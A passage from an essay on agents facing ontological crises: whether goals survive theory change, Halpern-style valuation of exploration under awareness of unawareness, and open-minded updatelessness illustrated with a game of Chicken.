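or 4 per cent. A lens maker who wanted to reduce reflections could keep that goal unchanged. A physicist who wanted to measure the Earth's speed through the ether could not.

Laudan's examples are good evidence that people keep changing their ontologies. They are weaker evidence for repeated crises, because they are examples of discarded theories, and most people's goals were never defined in terms of phlogiston or the ether. The examples also do not show whether the next change in physics will add new possibilities, redraw old boundaries or only make existing distinctions finer.

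Structural continuity also offers only limited reassurance. The equations that survived are easy to pick out once the new theory is known, but Fresnel's contemporaries had no obvious way to tell that his equations would outlast the ether. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that scientists could check in advance whether a concept is a natural latent over some part of their data, but the check would cover only data about which the later theory still agrees with the old one.

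The history is therefore much stronger evidence that an agent will keep revising its account of what exists than that its goals will keep becoming undefined. The risk is greatest for goals that refer to a theory's hidden objects, such as a utility function that a programmer wrote in terms of those objects.

### Planning for a change one cannot describe

An agent that expects to change its ontology again can prepare, even if it does not know what the change will be. In 2017 Karni and Vierø published a theory of decisions for people who suspect that they have overlooked something, a state called "awareness of unawareness". Halpern and colleagues apply a similar idea to agents that learn about causes.

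Their agent gives each action a a probability ξ(a) of leading to something it cannot explain. It also has a single number, v\*, for how much it expects such a discovery to be worth over the long run. The value of an action is then

ξ(a) · v\* + (1 − ξ(a)) · (the action's value according to the agent's current models).

The tribe with the morning ritual shows how this works. In Halpern and colleagues' version, the tribe values a day with the ritual at 9 and expects a day without it to be worth 0. Suppose it discounts each day by a further 10 per cent. Performing the ritual forever is then worth 9 / (1 − 0.9) = 90. If the tribe skips one morning and nothing surprising happens, it loses that day's 9 and carries on as before, which leaves a value of 81. With a probability ξ of a surprise, skipping the ritual is worthwhile if

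ξ · v\* + (1 − ξ) · 81 > 90.

| Probability of a surprise | Skipping is worthwhile if v\* is above |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99 |
| 0.1 | 171 |
| 0.01 | 981 |

A tribe that already expects 90 from its ordinary life has reason to explore only if it thinks a surprise is fairly likely or expects it to be very valuable. Halpern and colleagues observe that novelty becomes attractive mainly when the familiar options are poor. The agent revises its estimates of ξ as it gains experience, but the model does not specify where those estimates or v\* should come from.

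The model also assumes that the agent's utility remains meaningful after the discovery. Utility is a variable in every causal model, so the tribe can learn that the sun rises by itself without reconsidering what it values. After an ontological crisis, an agent may not know how to evaluate what it has found. It could still use v\* as a rough guess, but the number would refer to a standard it does not yet have.

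Center on Long-Term Risk's *Open-minded updatelessness* considers updateless agents, which choose a plan at the outset and stick to it whatever they later observe. If such an agent commits before it has thought of an important possibility, the plan may turn out badly. A closed-minded agent keeps to the plan anyway, while an open-minded one works out what prior it should have had at the beginning, given everything it is now aware of, and follows the plan that would have been best under that prior. According to the post, revising a prior in this way is not conditioning.

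The post's main example is a game of Chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and each must either dare or swerve. Alice's opponent moves first but can predict her policy perfectly. If she will dare whatever happens, a normal opponent foresees this and swerves. Alice then becomes aware of another kind of opponent, who always dares. Let p be the prior probability that she now thinks she should have given to this "crazy" type. The expected utilities of her two main policies are

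U(always dare) = −10p

U(swerve if the opponent dares) = −1.

Swerving is better if p is above 1/10. If Alice had just thought of the crazy type and split her belief evenly between the two, daring would be worth −5. An open-minded Alice would swerve, while a closed-minded one would ignore the new possibility and dare.

Being open-minded makes Alice exploitable. A normal opponent can dare just to make her think of the crazy type and swerve. She then gets −1 from an opponent who would otherwise have swerved and given her 0. The post shows that in some games no policy is both best under the revised prior and safe from this kind of exploitation. It recommends the policy that is best under the revised prior, because an Alice who had known about crazy opponents from the start would also have accepted the risk.

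One commenter on *Open-minded updatelessness* suggested that Alice could simply have allowed for unknown types of opponent when she made her plan. The reply was that such a catch-all may make her more cautious but does not tell her what to do once she has thought of a specific type. Another commenter argued that agents would compete to shape one another's awareness by acting strangely to force others to revise their priors. The post's defenders replied that this only gives others an incentive to reveal possibilities that the agent would have wanted to know about anyway. That seems right for an agent who wants to act well on a fuller view of the game, but an opponent can still choose when to reveal a possibility so as to gain from it.

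The method works for Alice because her payoffs stay fixed. She changes her opinion about who she is playing against, so she can use the same utilities to compare her old plan with a new one. If a discovery also affected what her utilities refer to, she would have to ask what she should have valued from the beginning. The post leaves open whether an agent should be open-minded about its values.
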